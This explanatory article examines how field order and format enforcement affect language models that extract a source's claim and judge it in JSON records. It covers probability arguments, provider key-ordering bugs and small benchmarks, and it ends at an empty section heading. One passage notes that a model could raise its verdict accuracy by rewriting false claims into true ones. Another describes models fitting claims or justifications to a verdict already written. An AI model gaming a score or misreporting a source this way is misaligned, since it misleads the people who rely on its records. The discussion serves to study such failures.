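# Field order and format constraints when language models extract claims and judge them

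## What is a record that holds a source's claim and the model's verdict?

A claim-and-verdict record is a short set of named fields that a language model fills in after reading a text. The claim field contains what the source asserts, whether or not it is true. The verdict field contains the model's own judgement of whether that claim is true. Some records also have a reason field, in which the model explains its verdict in free text.

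Developers like records because other software can sort and count them more easily than prose. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) describes structured output as a default way to label data and extract information with language models. The designer of a record must choose which field the model writes first and how strictly to enforce the format. Some researchers report that format restrictions make answers worse, while others attribute the decline to the prompts used in those experiments.

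### A leaflet about copper bracelets

Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "Copper bracelets cure arthritis". A model might return this record, in claim-first order:

```json
{
  "claim": "Copper bracelets cure arthritis.",
  "verdict": "false"
}
```

The verdict-first version holds the same two values:

```json
{
  "verdict": "false",
  "claim": "Copper bracelets cure arthritis."
}
```

Both records are in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format in which curly brackets enclose pairs of names and values. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, calls this structure an object and defines it as an unordered collection. It also notes that the libraries that read JSON differ in whether they expose the order. A program that looks up "verdict" gets "false" from either record. The model, however, has to write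 one field before the other, so for it the two records are different texts.

Behind the record stands a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. A short one for the leaflet could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "claim": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "What the leaflet asserts, whether or not it is true"
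    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["true", "false", "unclear"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["claim", "verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" line lists the permitted verdicts, "required" makes both fields compulsory, and the last line rules out any other fields. The model also reads the description, and its wording can strongly affect some models' answers. Lin gave models the correct definitions of four made-up categories in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but swapped the definitions in the schema. On a set of 48 short messages, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, while GPT-4.1's fell by only about three points.

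The verdict "false" rests on two trials and a small inference from them. *Copper Bracelets and Magnetic Wrist Straps for Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Richmond, Gunadasa and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which 70 patients wore four devices for five weeks each, in random order: a copper bracelet, a magnetic wrist strap, a weakly magnetic strap and a demagnetised strap. Average pain on a 100-point scale was 53.0 with the copper bracelet and 53.4 with the demagnetised strap, and inflammation and disease activity didn't differ significantly between the devices either. *Therapeutic effects of magnetic and copper bracelets in osteoarthritis* (2009), a trial with 45 patients, found much the same for the more common form of arthritis. Neither trial tested for a cure. But a bracelet that relieves pain and inflammation no more than a demagnetised strap is very unlikely to cure the disease, so "false"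 is a fair verdict, though a stricter judge might prefer "unclear".

### Why anyone wants both fields

A health agency that wants to know what claims appear in leaflets for people with arthritis needs to record each claim as written, even if it is false. Recording a claim does not mean the staff endorse it. They also need to store a verdict with each claim so that they can tell which ones are false. With verdicts alone, they could count the leaflets that are wrong but would not know what the errors were.

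Fact-checkers attach a record of this kind, called ClaimReview, to their articles so that search engines can recognise them. Its two central fields are "claimReviewed", for the text of the claim, and "reviewRating", for the rating (Search Engine Land, *A deep dive into the fact check structured data*). The sample record in Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview)* has "The world is flat" in the claim field, which shows that a record can hold a claim without endorsing it. In *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), contributors from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact argued for giving each claim its own entry, with its author and the places where it appears, so that readers could see when the same person repeats it or others spread it. Google has since decided to phase out ClaimReview results in its search pages, as Poynter (2025) reported, but a record of who asserts what has many uses outside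 search.

Researchers who use language models for extraction ask for the same separation. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that answers questions about scholarly papers, prompts its model to take claims from a paragraph without adding outside information. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more explicit extraction prompt, which calls for claims exactly as stated, "even if the information appears incorrect or false". Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) give the reason in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. Their system splits a generated text into single claims and checks each one against a source document. It copies the claims word for word because otherwise it might check "silently corrected paraphrases" and miss the error in the original.

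### How a model writes the record

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a bracket. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For an input x and an output of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

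P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model computes each token's probability only from the tokens before it, so the order of the fields could matter. In a claim-first record, the model uses the finished claim as input when it computes the verdict. When the verdict comes first, a word such as "false" is already in the input when the model starts to word the claim.

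A model cannot change a field after writing it. If it has written "Copper bracelets may help with arthritis" in the claim field, it can only write a second field that fits that text or conflicts with it. A developer can run the model again, but that produces a new record and leaves the old one unchanged. An application can also show users the record as it is written, and OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* covers how to display JSON fields one by one while the model is still generating the rest.

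Many current models also generate hidden reasoning, or thinking, which is text that comes before the visible answer. Developers can often turn it off or set its level, and Lin ran several models both without reasoning and at a medium setting. Because this text precedes both fields, a model may reach a verdict of "false" there before it starts the record, whichever field comes first.

### Three ways to get JSON

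The simplest way to get such a record is a format request, in which the prompt asks for JSON with a claim field and a verdict field but nothing enforces that format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide to the company's Claude models, warns that even careful prompting can produce invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types. In the leaflet task, a model might leave out the verdict or write "mostly false" when the schema permits three other values.

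Constrained decoding removes that freedom. The service compiles the schema into a grammar and, at each step of generation, blocks every token that would break it, so the verdict field can hold only one of the three permitted values. A refusal, or an answer that hits the length limit, can still break the schema. The guarantee covers only the answer's format, and OpenAI cautions that the values may still be wrong and that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, a leaflet about bus times contains no health claim, but the model must still fill a required claim field unless the designer provides for an empty answer.

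An older setting, JSON mode, lies in between. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that JSON mode makes models more reliable at producing valid JSON but doesn't guarantee a particular schema, so a record with a single field called "answer" would pass. Results about "JSON output" can therefore come from settings that enforce the format to quite different degrees.

For a tool call, also called a function call, the developer describes a function that the model may use, such as "save_record" with a claim and a verdict as its parameters. The model writes the arguments as JSON, and the developer's program runs the function. Developers use tool calls mainly to connect models to databases and other software, but they work just as well for collecting a record. Depending on the settings, a tool call either requests a format or enforces the schema through constrained decoding.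 Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might supply the word "two", but strict mode constrains the tokens so that Claude supplies the number 2.

When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic constrains the model's decoding and also automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effect of enforcing the format from the effect of the added instructions.

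### How a record can go wrong

Claim fidelity is how closely the claim field matches what the source says, including its strength and hedges. Verdict accuracy is how often the verdict field is correct. A checker can score claim fidelity from the leaflet alone but needs the trials to score verdict accuracy. Oukelmoun and colleagues make a similar distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, and factuality, which is agreement with knowledge about the world.

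Either can fail while the other holds, as these possible records for the leaflet show:

| Claim field | Verdict field | Claim fidelity | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper bracelets cure arthritis. | false | holds | holds |
| Copper bracelets may ease arthritis symptoms. | false | fails | holds |
| Copper bracelets cure arthritis. | true | holds | fails |
| Copper bracelets do not cure arthritis. | true | fails | depends on which claim the checker scores |

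In the second record, the model has softened the claim. The verdict is still defensible, because the trials found no relief of symptoms beyond placebo. But the health agency would classify the leaflet as cautious and undercount the leaflets that promise a cure. In the third record, the claim is recorded accurately but the verdict is wrong. The agency's data on claims stays correct, but anyone who relies on the verdict gets bad medical advice.

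The last record misreports the leaflet by turning a false promise into a sound warning. The verdict "true" is therefore correct for the sentence in the record but not for the one in the leaflet. Whoever scores verdicts has to decide which sentence the verdict is about. For a map of sources, it should be the leaflet's, because otherwise a model could raise its verdict accuracy by rewriting false claims into true ones.

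Extraction can also misrepresent a source by making its claim too strong. The prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* calls for exact extraction, but it also tells the model to extract the plain factual association from hedged wording such as "may be" or "might be". The model could then turn a leaflet's "copper bracelets may relieve stiffness" into "copper bracelets relieve stiffness". The unhedged version is convenient for someone who wants a statement to look up, but it overstates the leaflet's claim.

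Mismatches of this general kind are common enough to matter in a large deployed system. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written summaries in Google's search results into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the pages its summary cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims had no support there, mostly because the retrieved page text did not address the claim. The match between a claim and its cited page, which they call claim fidelity, was largely independent of the source's quality. This suggests that a credible source is little protection against a poor report of it. The summaries had no verdict field, so the study gives no error rate for records like the leaflet's.

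### Order and format

One question is whether claim fidelity or verdict accuracy changes when the model writes the verdict before the claim. Another is whether either of them, or the reasoning behind the verdict, suffers when the model must write strict JSON instead of free-form prose. A developer can swap the two fields without changing how the format is enforced, or keep the claim first and switch from a format request to constrained decoding. Field order determines what text the model already has as input when it writes each field. The format determines which tokens the model may write, and often what its instructions contain.

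Experiments can easily mix the effects of format and field order. Suppose a researcher lets a model discuss the leaflet in prose and give its verdict at the end, then compares this with a JSON record whose first field is the verdict. If the JSON answers are worse, the cause may be the format, or it may be that the model had to judge before it had written anything about the claim.

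## Why could the order of the fields change what they say?

Suppose a developer keeps the format fixed and swaps only the two fields. Probability theory alone gives no reason for the record to change. Let c be the text of the claim field, v the verdict, and x everything the model reads beforehand. The probability of a whole record is

p(c, v | x) = p(c | x) × p(v | x, c) = p(v | x) × p(c | x, v)

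The first product describes a record that puts the claim first, and the second describes one that puts the verdict first. Both give the probability of the same claim and verdict. More generally, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that, under any true probability distribution, a sequence of tokens has the same probability whether one calculates it forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order.

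If a perfectly consistent model sampled, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, it would produce each record equally often in either order. Real systems fall short of this because a model's probabilities in one order may not agree with its probabilities in the other, and because the software often picks the most likely token at each step instead of sampling.

### A worked example

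The second reason is enough to change both fields, even in a model with perfectly consistent probabilities. Take the leaflet that promises "Copper bracelets cure arthritis", and suppose the model is torn between copying that claim exactly and softening it to "Copper bracelets may ease arthritis symptoms". These are invented probabilities for the four possible records:

| | "false" | "true" | Either verdict |
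|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Softened claim | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Either claim | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In claim-first order, the exact claim is more likely than the softened one, 0.55 to 0.45. Given the exact claim, "false" has a probability of 0.35 / 0.55, or about 0.64, so the record contains the exact claim and "false". In verdict-first order, "true" is more likely than "false", 0.60 to 0.40. Given "true", the softened claim has a probability of 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, so the record contains the softened claim and "true". The two records differ in both fields even though they come from the same table.

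Claim-first order happens to give the correct record here, but it misses the most likely one, which is the softened claim with "true". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole sequence. Classifier chains, which predict several labels for one item, each from the labels before it, have the same problem. According to the review *Classifier Chains* (2019), the original method follows a single greedy path and may miss the most likely combination.

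Many systems use a setting between sampling and greedy decoding, in which developers lower the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Temperature raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). At a temperature of 0.5, the power is two. Applied to each field in turn, that setting yields the exact claim with "false" in about 45% of claim-first records but only 30% of verdict-first ones. Applied to whole records, it would give 38% in either order. Models work like the field-by-field case, though strictly they apply temperature to each token. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls this method myopic because it does not preserve the rescaled probabilities of whole outputs.

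In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles. Its single ratings agreed better with experts' ratings at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, than at higher temperatures.

The table treats each claim as one choice, whereas a model writes it token by token. The simplification is still reasonable because the two claims share their first two words and then differ at "cure" or "may", so one token can decide which claim the record contains. But if the softened wordings split their probability among "may", "might" and "can", "cure" can be more likely than any one of them even when a softened claim is more likely overall.

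The example depends on the claim's wording being uncertain and linked to the verdict. If the two fields were independent, with the same total probabilities of 0.55 for the exact claim and 0.60 for "true", greedy decoding would pick the exact claim and "true" in either order. Order also can't matter if the model is certain to copy the claim word for word, because the verdict then can't change the wording.

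### Probabilities that do not agree

Even with sampling, the two orders can give different records if the model's probabilities conflict. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) shows that an ordinary next-token model provides exactly as many free probabilities as are needed to define one distribution over strings, so its left-to-right probabilities can't contradict each other. But a claim-first record and a verdict-first record are different strings, even though the developer counts them as the same record. They also usually follow different prompts, because the instructions or the schema list the fields in a different order. The model therefore computes a separate probability for each, and nothing in that computation forces the two to match.

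In the worked example, when the claim comes first, the total probability of "false" is 0.40, made up of 0.35 with the exact claim and 0.05 with the softened one. If the model writes "false" half the time when the verdict comes first, the two orders will produce different mixtures of records, however many samples the developer draws.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the probabilities that seven current models gave were consistent with each other. In one set of questions, the model read reports from news sources with known track records. In separate calls, it gave the probability that a claim was true, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful or careless. The first probability should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus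 5.5, the average gap was under two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The models stated these probabilities as numbers, which may differ from the probabilities with which a model picks its next word.

Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, blanked out two neighbouring tokens and computed the probability of the original pair twice, once filling the left blank first and once filling the right blank first. All the models they examined gave inconsistent results, and among models that write left to right, the discrepancies grew with size. By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five model families, larger models revised their probabilities for whole propositions more consistently. Bayes' theorem is a rearrangement of the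 equality between the two products above, so this result also bears on order. It is probably the better guide, because a claim and a verdict resemble propositions more than neighbouring tokens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate the theorem when they update on evidence in a prompt, but do much better with hidden reasoning and the ability to run code.

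One order may also be harder for a model to learn. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a joint probability can be factored in any order, but that some orders are easier to predict than others. Teisseyre (2016), in *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning*, constructed a case with two yes-or-no labels in which a simple statistical model can match the true probabilities exactly in one order but not the other. In language models, the size of the effect depends on how unnatural the order is. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models assigned very similar probabilities to the same texts, though the forward models did slightly better, and the scrambled models did far worse. Swapping two fields should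 be a much milder change than scrambling, because the words inside each field stay in their usual order.

### Fitting the later field to the earlier one

Inconsistent probabilities and greedy decoding explain how the order of the fields could matter, but predicting which way a field's value will shift requires a more specific mechanism. There are five candidates, and several can operate at once.

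The simplest explanation is that a model writes the later field to fit the earlier one. In a verdict-first record, "true" would then lead the model to write a more defensible claim, such as "may ease arthritis symptoms", and "false" might lead it to write a cruder claim than the leaflet makes. In a claim-first record, the verdict would depend on the claim's wording, which is partly appropriate because a softer claim can deserve a different verdict. The claim, however, should depend only on the leaflet, so the verdict shouldn't influence it.

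A developer can test whether the verdict affects the claim by filling in the verdict, "true" in one run and "false" in another, and having the model write the claim for the same leaflet. If the claims are the same, the verdict does not affect them. To test whether the claim's wording affects the verdict, the developer can fill in an exact or a softened claim and compare the model's verdicts.

Experiments on other tasks make it plausible that earlier fields influence later ones. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a summary's coherence and then its factual consistency in one answer. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. GPT-4 might also give closely related scores in separate answers, so writing them together may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct test with GPT-3.5, they moved the coherence score from first to later positions in the answer.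 The score's agreement with experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.400 in first position to 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth.

A score in the prompt can have a similar influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that information about an earlier score lowered the new scores given by seven of eight models, though the design doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text around it.

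Factual errors can also lead to more errors. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Hard topics alone could produce this pattern, but when Chakrabarti used a stronger model as a reference to adjust the token probabilities only in the gap between two unsupported claims, 21–60% of the second errors disappeared. This is good evidence that earlier text affects what follows, though none of these experiments had a claim field that the model was supposed to copy from a source.

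### A verdict without written grounds

A model that writes its verdict first has to choose it before writing any reasons. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes the danger for yes-or-no questions, where the model commits to an answer in a single step, even if the question needs several, and then explains that answer. The verdict on the copper leaflet takes several steps, from recalling the trials to inferring what they imply for a cure.

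Under this mechanism, verdicts should be less accurate when they come before a reason field, especially for claims that take several steps to judge. The effect should be much smaller in a record with only a claim and a verdict, because restating "Copper bracelets cure arthritis" adds no evidence about whether they do. The extracted claim should be the same in either order, unless the model writes a mistaken verdict first and then fits the claim to it.

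Evidence against this explanation would be verdicts that are equally accurate whether the reason field comes before or after the verdict, when the claims are difficult and hidden reasoning is turned off. Equal accuracy on easy claims would be only weak evidence, because a model can judge those in one step. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that ordinary left-to-right models lose accuracy when told to answer before reasoning, while diffusion models, which fill in all positions of a text over repeated passes, largely avoid the loss.

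### A restated claim as the thing to judge

A leaflet on copper bracelets might promise a cure and also say that the bracelets are comfortable and that many patients wear them. If a model writes "false" first, it isn't yet clear which claim the verdict applies to, and the model might then put the true statement about comfort in the claim field. Writing the claim first makes this clear, because the verdict directly follows a specific claim.

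If this is right, verdict-first records should contain more verdicts that don't belong to the claim beside them. The difference should be large for leaflets with many claims and disappear for those with only one. The claim field could change too, since a model that has already written "false" may select a different sentence that fits that verdict. Finding mismatched pairs equally often in both orders, on leaflets with many claims, would count against the explanation.

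Claim-first order also has a risk. If a model softens the claim when it fills in the claim field, it may then judge the softened version, and the error would carry over into its verdict on the leaflet.

The nearest experimental evidence concerns justifications, not restated claims. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave the diffusion model LLaDA-8B real-world claims with evidence and forced it to accept a wrong verdict. The model wrote a justification for that verdict in 56% of cases, but in the other 44% its justification supported the right answer. Devasier then fed the flawed justifications back, hid words such as "true" and "false", and asked for the verdict again. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model had justifications written by human fact-checkers, so the verdict depended on the text beside it. A claim field could have a much smaller effect, because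 a restated claim contains no arguments.

### A schema that lists the fields in advance

When the prompt includes the schema, the model can take the second field into account while writing the first. In a verdict-first record, it can identify the relevant claim in the leaflet before choosing a verdict, which should shrink the difference between the orders. In a claim-first record, the upcoming verdict could affect the claim. If that verdict is likely to be "false", the model might word the claim more cautiously or select the claim that is easiest to refute.

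A developer can test whether a model anticipates the verdict when it writes the claim by removing the verdict field. With hidden reasoning off, the developer compares the claim from a claim-only record with the claim from a claim-first record. The model has written nothing before the claim in either case, so fitting to an earlier field can't explain a difference. Matching claims would count against anticipation. The same test works for verdicts, using a verdict-only record and a verdict-first one.

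Lin's experiment with swapped definitions shows that some models act on what a schema contains, but its task had only one output field, so it can't show that mentioning a verdict changes a claim. Anticipation also makes the two orders harder to compare, because reordering the schema changes the prompt as well as the order of the output, if the service writes the fields in the declared order.

### Hidden reasoning before both fields

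Hidden reasoning can make the order of the visible fields irrelevant. If the model has already worked out that the leaflet promises a cure and that the promise is false, it only has to copy those two decisions into the record. In the worked example, one cell of the table then holds nearly all the probability, so even greedy decoding reaches it whichever field comes first. If this is right, changing the order should affect neither field while hidden reasoning is on, and differences should appear when the developer turns it off.

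Devasier's results with Qwen3-8B fit the prediction. With thinking on, the model's accuracy differed by only 1.5 points between putting the verdict first and putting the justification first. But hidden reasoning doesn't always replace a written reason. In Lin's test with made-up categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already using hidden reasoning at its medium setting, and adding a required reason field before the label still raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 99.2%. A longer chain of thought also doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities. In Potash's tests, the two most coherent models used 400–500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400–7,200.

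If a model reaches a verdict in its hidden reasoning, that verdict could distort the claim equally in both field orders, and a test that only swaps the fields would find no difference. To detect the distortion, a developer needs a third set of records from a prompt that asks for the claim and never mentions a judgement.

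## Do model services keep the declared order, and what have practitioners measured?

A developer who lists the claim before the verdict in a schema probably expects the model to write them in that order. But JSON objects are officially unordered, so a service can rearrange the fields before the model starts writing and still return a valid record. Google's Gemini models did this for much of 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promised to follow the schema's order, although Anthropic makes an exception for optional fields and users have reported failures, especially in Gemini's tool calls.

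### Gemini's alphabetical order

Users on Google's developer forum have complained about output fields arriving in the wrong order. In *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, a thread from 2024, a user wanted the model to reason about a country of origin before giving the country's code, but the code came first. In *Output order in structured outputs*, another user declared a "reasoning" field before "primary_categories" and got them in reverse. After the user renamed "reasoning" to "explanation", it came first. Both results fit alphabetical order.

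In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo (2024) ran 100 randomly generated schemas to check whether the alphabetical ordering was a coincidence. Every output had its fields in alphabetical order. A user in *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema* suggested that this happened because Google's Python library stored the fields in a map, which doesn't preserve order, instead of a list. If that is right, the developer's order was lost before the request reached the model.

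The simplest workaround was to choose field names that sorted alphabetically into the desired order. Forum users prefixed names with letters, as in "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories". Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution" so that "reasoning" would come first, and recovered much of the accuracy lost when Gemini enforced the schema.

Google also had a setting for this, propertyOrdering, which lists the field names in the order the developer wants. It worked in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, but not everywhere else. A user in *Generating the structured output in a specific order* had the ordering problem with four Gemini models and found that Google AI Studio, the company's site for trying out models, didn't seem to support the setting. Castillo couldn't get it to work in the Python library either.

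Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, which lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Gemini, had a different fault. In *Structured outputs propertyOrdering field not respected when using the OpenAI compatible API*, a user sent the same request five times and got the wrong order three times, while Google's own library returned the right order. Each of the three wrong records had a different order, so alphabetical sorting can't explain them all. yiling asked about the same interface in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, and a reply said that it did preserve the order, based on a quick check of an example from the documentation, which could easily have missed a fault that appears in only some outputs.

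Alphabetical sorting like this could ruin an experiment without anyone noticing. The names "claim", "reason" and "verdict" are already in alphabetical order, so a developer who used them to compare claim-first with verdict-first records on Gemini 1.5 would have received claim-first records both times, and might have concluded that order has no effect. With the names "answer" and "reasoning", the answer would have come first both times.

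### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's Structured Outputs writes fields in the order the schema lists them, according to the August 2026 version of its guide. Every field must be required, but a developer can allow null, JSON's marker for an empty value, in a field that may have nothing to report. OpenAI doesn't promise any field order in JSON mode.

Some users have still received fields in the wrong order. One reported this in *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs Despite Specified Sequence*, even with strict mode on. A user in *Structured output JSON reorder in playground* found that the model followed the schema, but that OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, sometimes rearranged the schema when the user saved or edited it. The output could then have an order that the developer didn't choose.

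Anthropic also keeps the schema's order, but puts all required fields before all optional ones. This matters for a developer who sees the reason field as a useful extra and leaves it out of the required list:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "claim": { "type": "string" },
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["true", "false", "unclear"]
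    }
  },
  "required": ["claim", "verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema lists the reason before the verdict, but "reason" is not a required field, so Claude would write the claim, then the verdict, and then the reason, if it wrote one at all. Adding "reason" to the required list fixes the order.

Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a request if the schema describes a field as Claude's thinking or step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Older tests of field order often included a JSON field for step-by-step reasoning, so a developer who repeats them on a current Claude model may have to reword the schema.

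Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (November 2025) that the service now preserves the schema's field order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including through the OpenAI-compatible interface. The *Structured Outputs Guide* for gemini-ex, an independent software library, still tells developers to specify the order explicitly for the older Gemini 2.0 models.

The example in Google's announcement, in which Gemini classifies a scam message, can't confirm the change because the expected fields, "reason" and "spam_type", are in alphabetical order anyway. A recipe example in *เอาต์พุตที่มีโครงสร้าง*, the Thai edition of Google's guide to structured outputs, is more informative because, in September 2026, its sample answer put the recipe's name before the ingredients, as in the schema. Alphabetical sorting would have put the ingredients first. The same edition's list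 of supported schema keywords doesn't include propertyOrdering, which suggests that developers are now meant to rely on the schema's order.

Tool calls are less certain to keep the declared order. In a late 2025 bug report, *Gemini Function Calling does not respect response schema field ordering*, raghav-malik-bst declared arguments named alpha, beta and gamma, and Gemini wrote them as beta, gamma, alpha. Alphabetical sorting would have kept the declared order, so this was a separate fault. A year earlier, Castillo had found the order in Gemini's tool calls hard to predict and impossible to control, and so left them out of the benchmarks. Structured output is therefore a safer choice than a tool call for a claim-and-verdict record on Gemini.

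### Models on a developer's own server

Developers who run a model themselves rely on the serving software, rather than a company's promise, to keep the declared field order. One popular program, vLLM, can use several libraries for constrained decoding. One of them, LM Format Enforcer, has a setting, LMFE_STRICT_JSON_FIELD_ORDER, that is supposed to keep fields in the declared order. A user in *Does LMFE_STRICT_JSON_FIELD_ORDER not work?* turned it on and reported that the model still sometimes wrote its response before its reasoning. The same user said Outlines, another of these libraries, failed in the same way.

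*How can I create machine-readable output in a specific order?* contains a very similar complaint about vLLM and the same setting, where the software enforced JSON but not the order. The same person may have written both posts. The user in the first thread later noticed other errors, such as a missing quotation mark, so the problem may have affected constrained decoding as a whole. Neither post includes a count of failures, so they don't establish how often vLLM gets the order wrong, but they are a good reason to check the order on one's own server.

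Changing the field order can also reduce the accuracy of a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on examples of a particular task. Developers sometimes cite a result from Predibase, the company behind the LoRAX serving software. According to second-hand accounts, Predibase had fine-tuned a model to write fields in one order, and the model's accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.650 when the schema forced it to write them alphabetically.

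The model had learned from examples in one order and then had to write in another, so the text before each field looked different from anything in those examples. That drop of about 15 points therefore isn't evidence that writing the verdict first causes bias. Scores might fall just as much if a model fine-tuned on verdict-first records had to write the claim first. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning one model on each order and testing both models in both orders. If each did best in the order it had learned, the mismatch would be the cause, but if both did better with the claim first, that order would have an advantage of its own.

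### Three small tests

The best-known informal tests swap an answer field and a reason field. They show how much worse a model does, on some tasks, when it has to answer before it writes any reasoning. They can't show whether a verdict changes the wording of a claim, because none of them has a claim field.

Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, found the largest effect. Singh asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models without hidden reasoning, for JSON with the "reasoning" field either before or after the "answer" field. The tasks were school maths problems from the GSM8K set, joining the last letters of a list of names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Singh gives no sample sizes, so the table below shows those implied by the published confidence intervals.

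Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs: don’t put the cart before the horse*, ran GPT-4o three times on reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark. The reported percentages and intervals are consistent with a set of about 50 questions.

| Test | Model | Task | Questions | Reason first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | GPT-4o-mini | School maths | about 500 | 94.2% | 31.8% |
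| Singh | GPT-4o-mini | Last letters | about 150 | 90.0% | 2.7% |
| Singh | GPT-4o-mini | Swapped objects | about 250 | 79.7% | 14.2% |
| Singh | GPT-4o | School maths | about 1,300 | 95.8% | 53.8% |
| Castillo | GPT-4o | LiveBench reasoning | about 50, three times | 46.7% | 33.3% |

These results come from prompts without worked examples. When Singh added examples with the fields in the matching order, GPT-4o-mini's answer-first scores rose by only about two to three points. The gaps between field orders are too wide to be sampling error. They would be expected on problems with several steps, where a reason field that follows the answer comes too late to help.

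Castillo's 13-point gap is less secure because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 35% to 58% for reason-first and from 23% to 45% for answer-first. But Castillo tested both orders on the same questions, and comparing the results question by question gave a p-value below 0.01. A gap this large would therefore be unlikely if order made no difference.

Because Castillo's test used JSON mode, its program also compared the order of the fields in each answer with the expected order, and asked the model again if they didn't match. It checked the order before converting the text into a Pydantic object, a Python data structure. The object's fields follow the developer's definition whatever order the model used, so a developer who looks only at the object could miss a reordering.

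Aleksiev, in *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, found much smaller differences on a different kind of task. Four OpenAI models looked at paintings and named the style. In a harder version, the model had to turn the style into a number, add two, and choose the string with that many letters from a list of random strings. The post gives these accuracies, without sample sizes or confidence intervals:

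| Model | Style, reason first | Style, answer first | Style and string, reason first | Style and string, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.4% | 52.3% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.2% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 49.6% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1% | 42.1% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On the simple version, the order changed accuracy by less than two points for every model, and neither order was consistently better. This agrees with the maths results more than it seems to, because written reasoning adds little when a model can recognise a style in one step, as it often can.

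The harder version should have favoured reasoning, but only GPT-4.1-mini showed a clear gain. Scores were so low that the test could hardly detect a gain. With 30 strings in the list, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini did barely better than that when it answered first. Models also struggle to count letters because they read text as tokens, and a few sentences of reasoning may not have been enough to overcome that. Aleksiev's results are therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter on difficult tasks.

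Judging the copper-bracelet leaflet probably takes more reasoning than recognising a painting's style but less than solving a maths problem, so writing the reason before the verdict could help a little or a lot. Singh's 62-point gap on school maths doesn't show how much a developer would gain by switching a two-field record from verdict-first to claim-first, because a restated claim isn't a reason.

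The gap may also be much smaller on current models that use hidden reasoning. All three tests used models from 2024 and early 2025 that answer without it.

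## Does the verdict change when it is written first?

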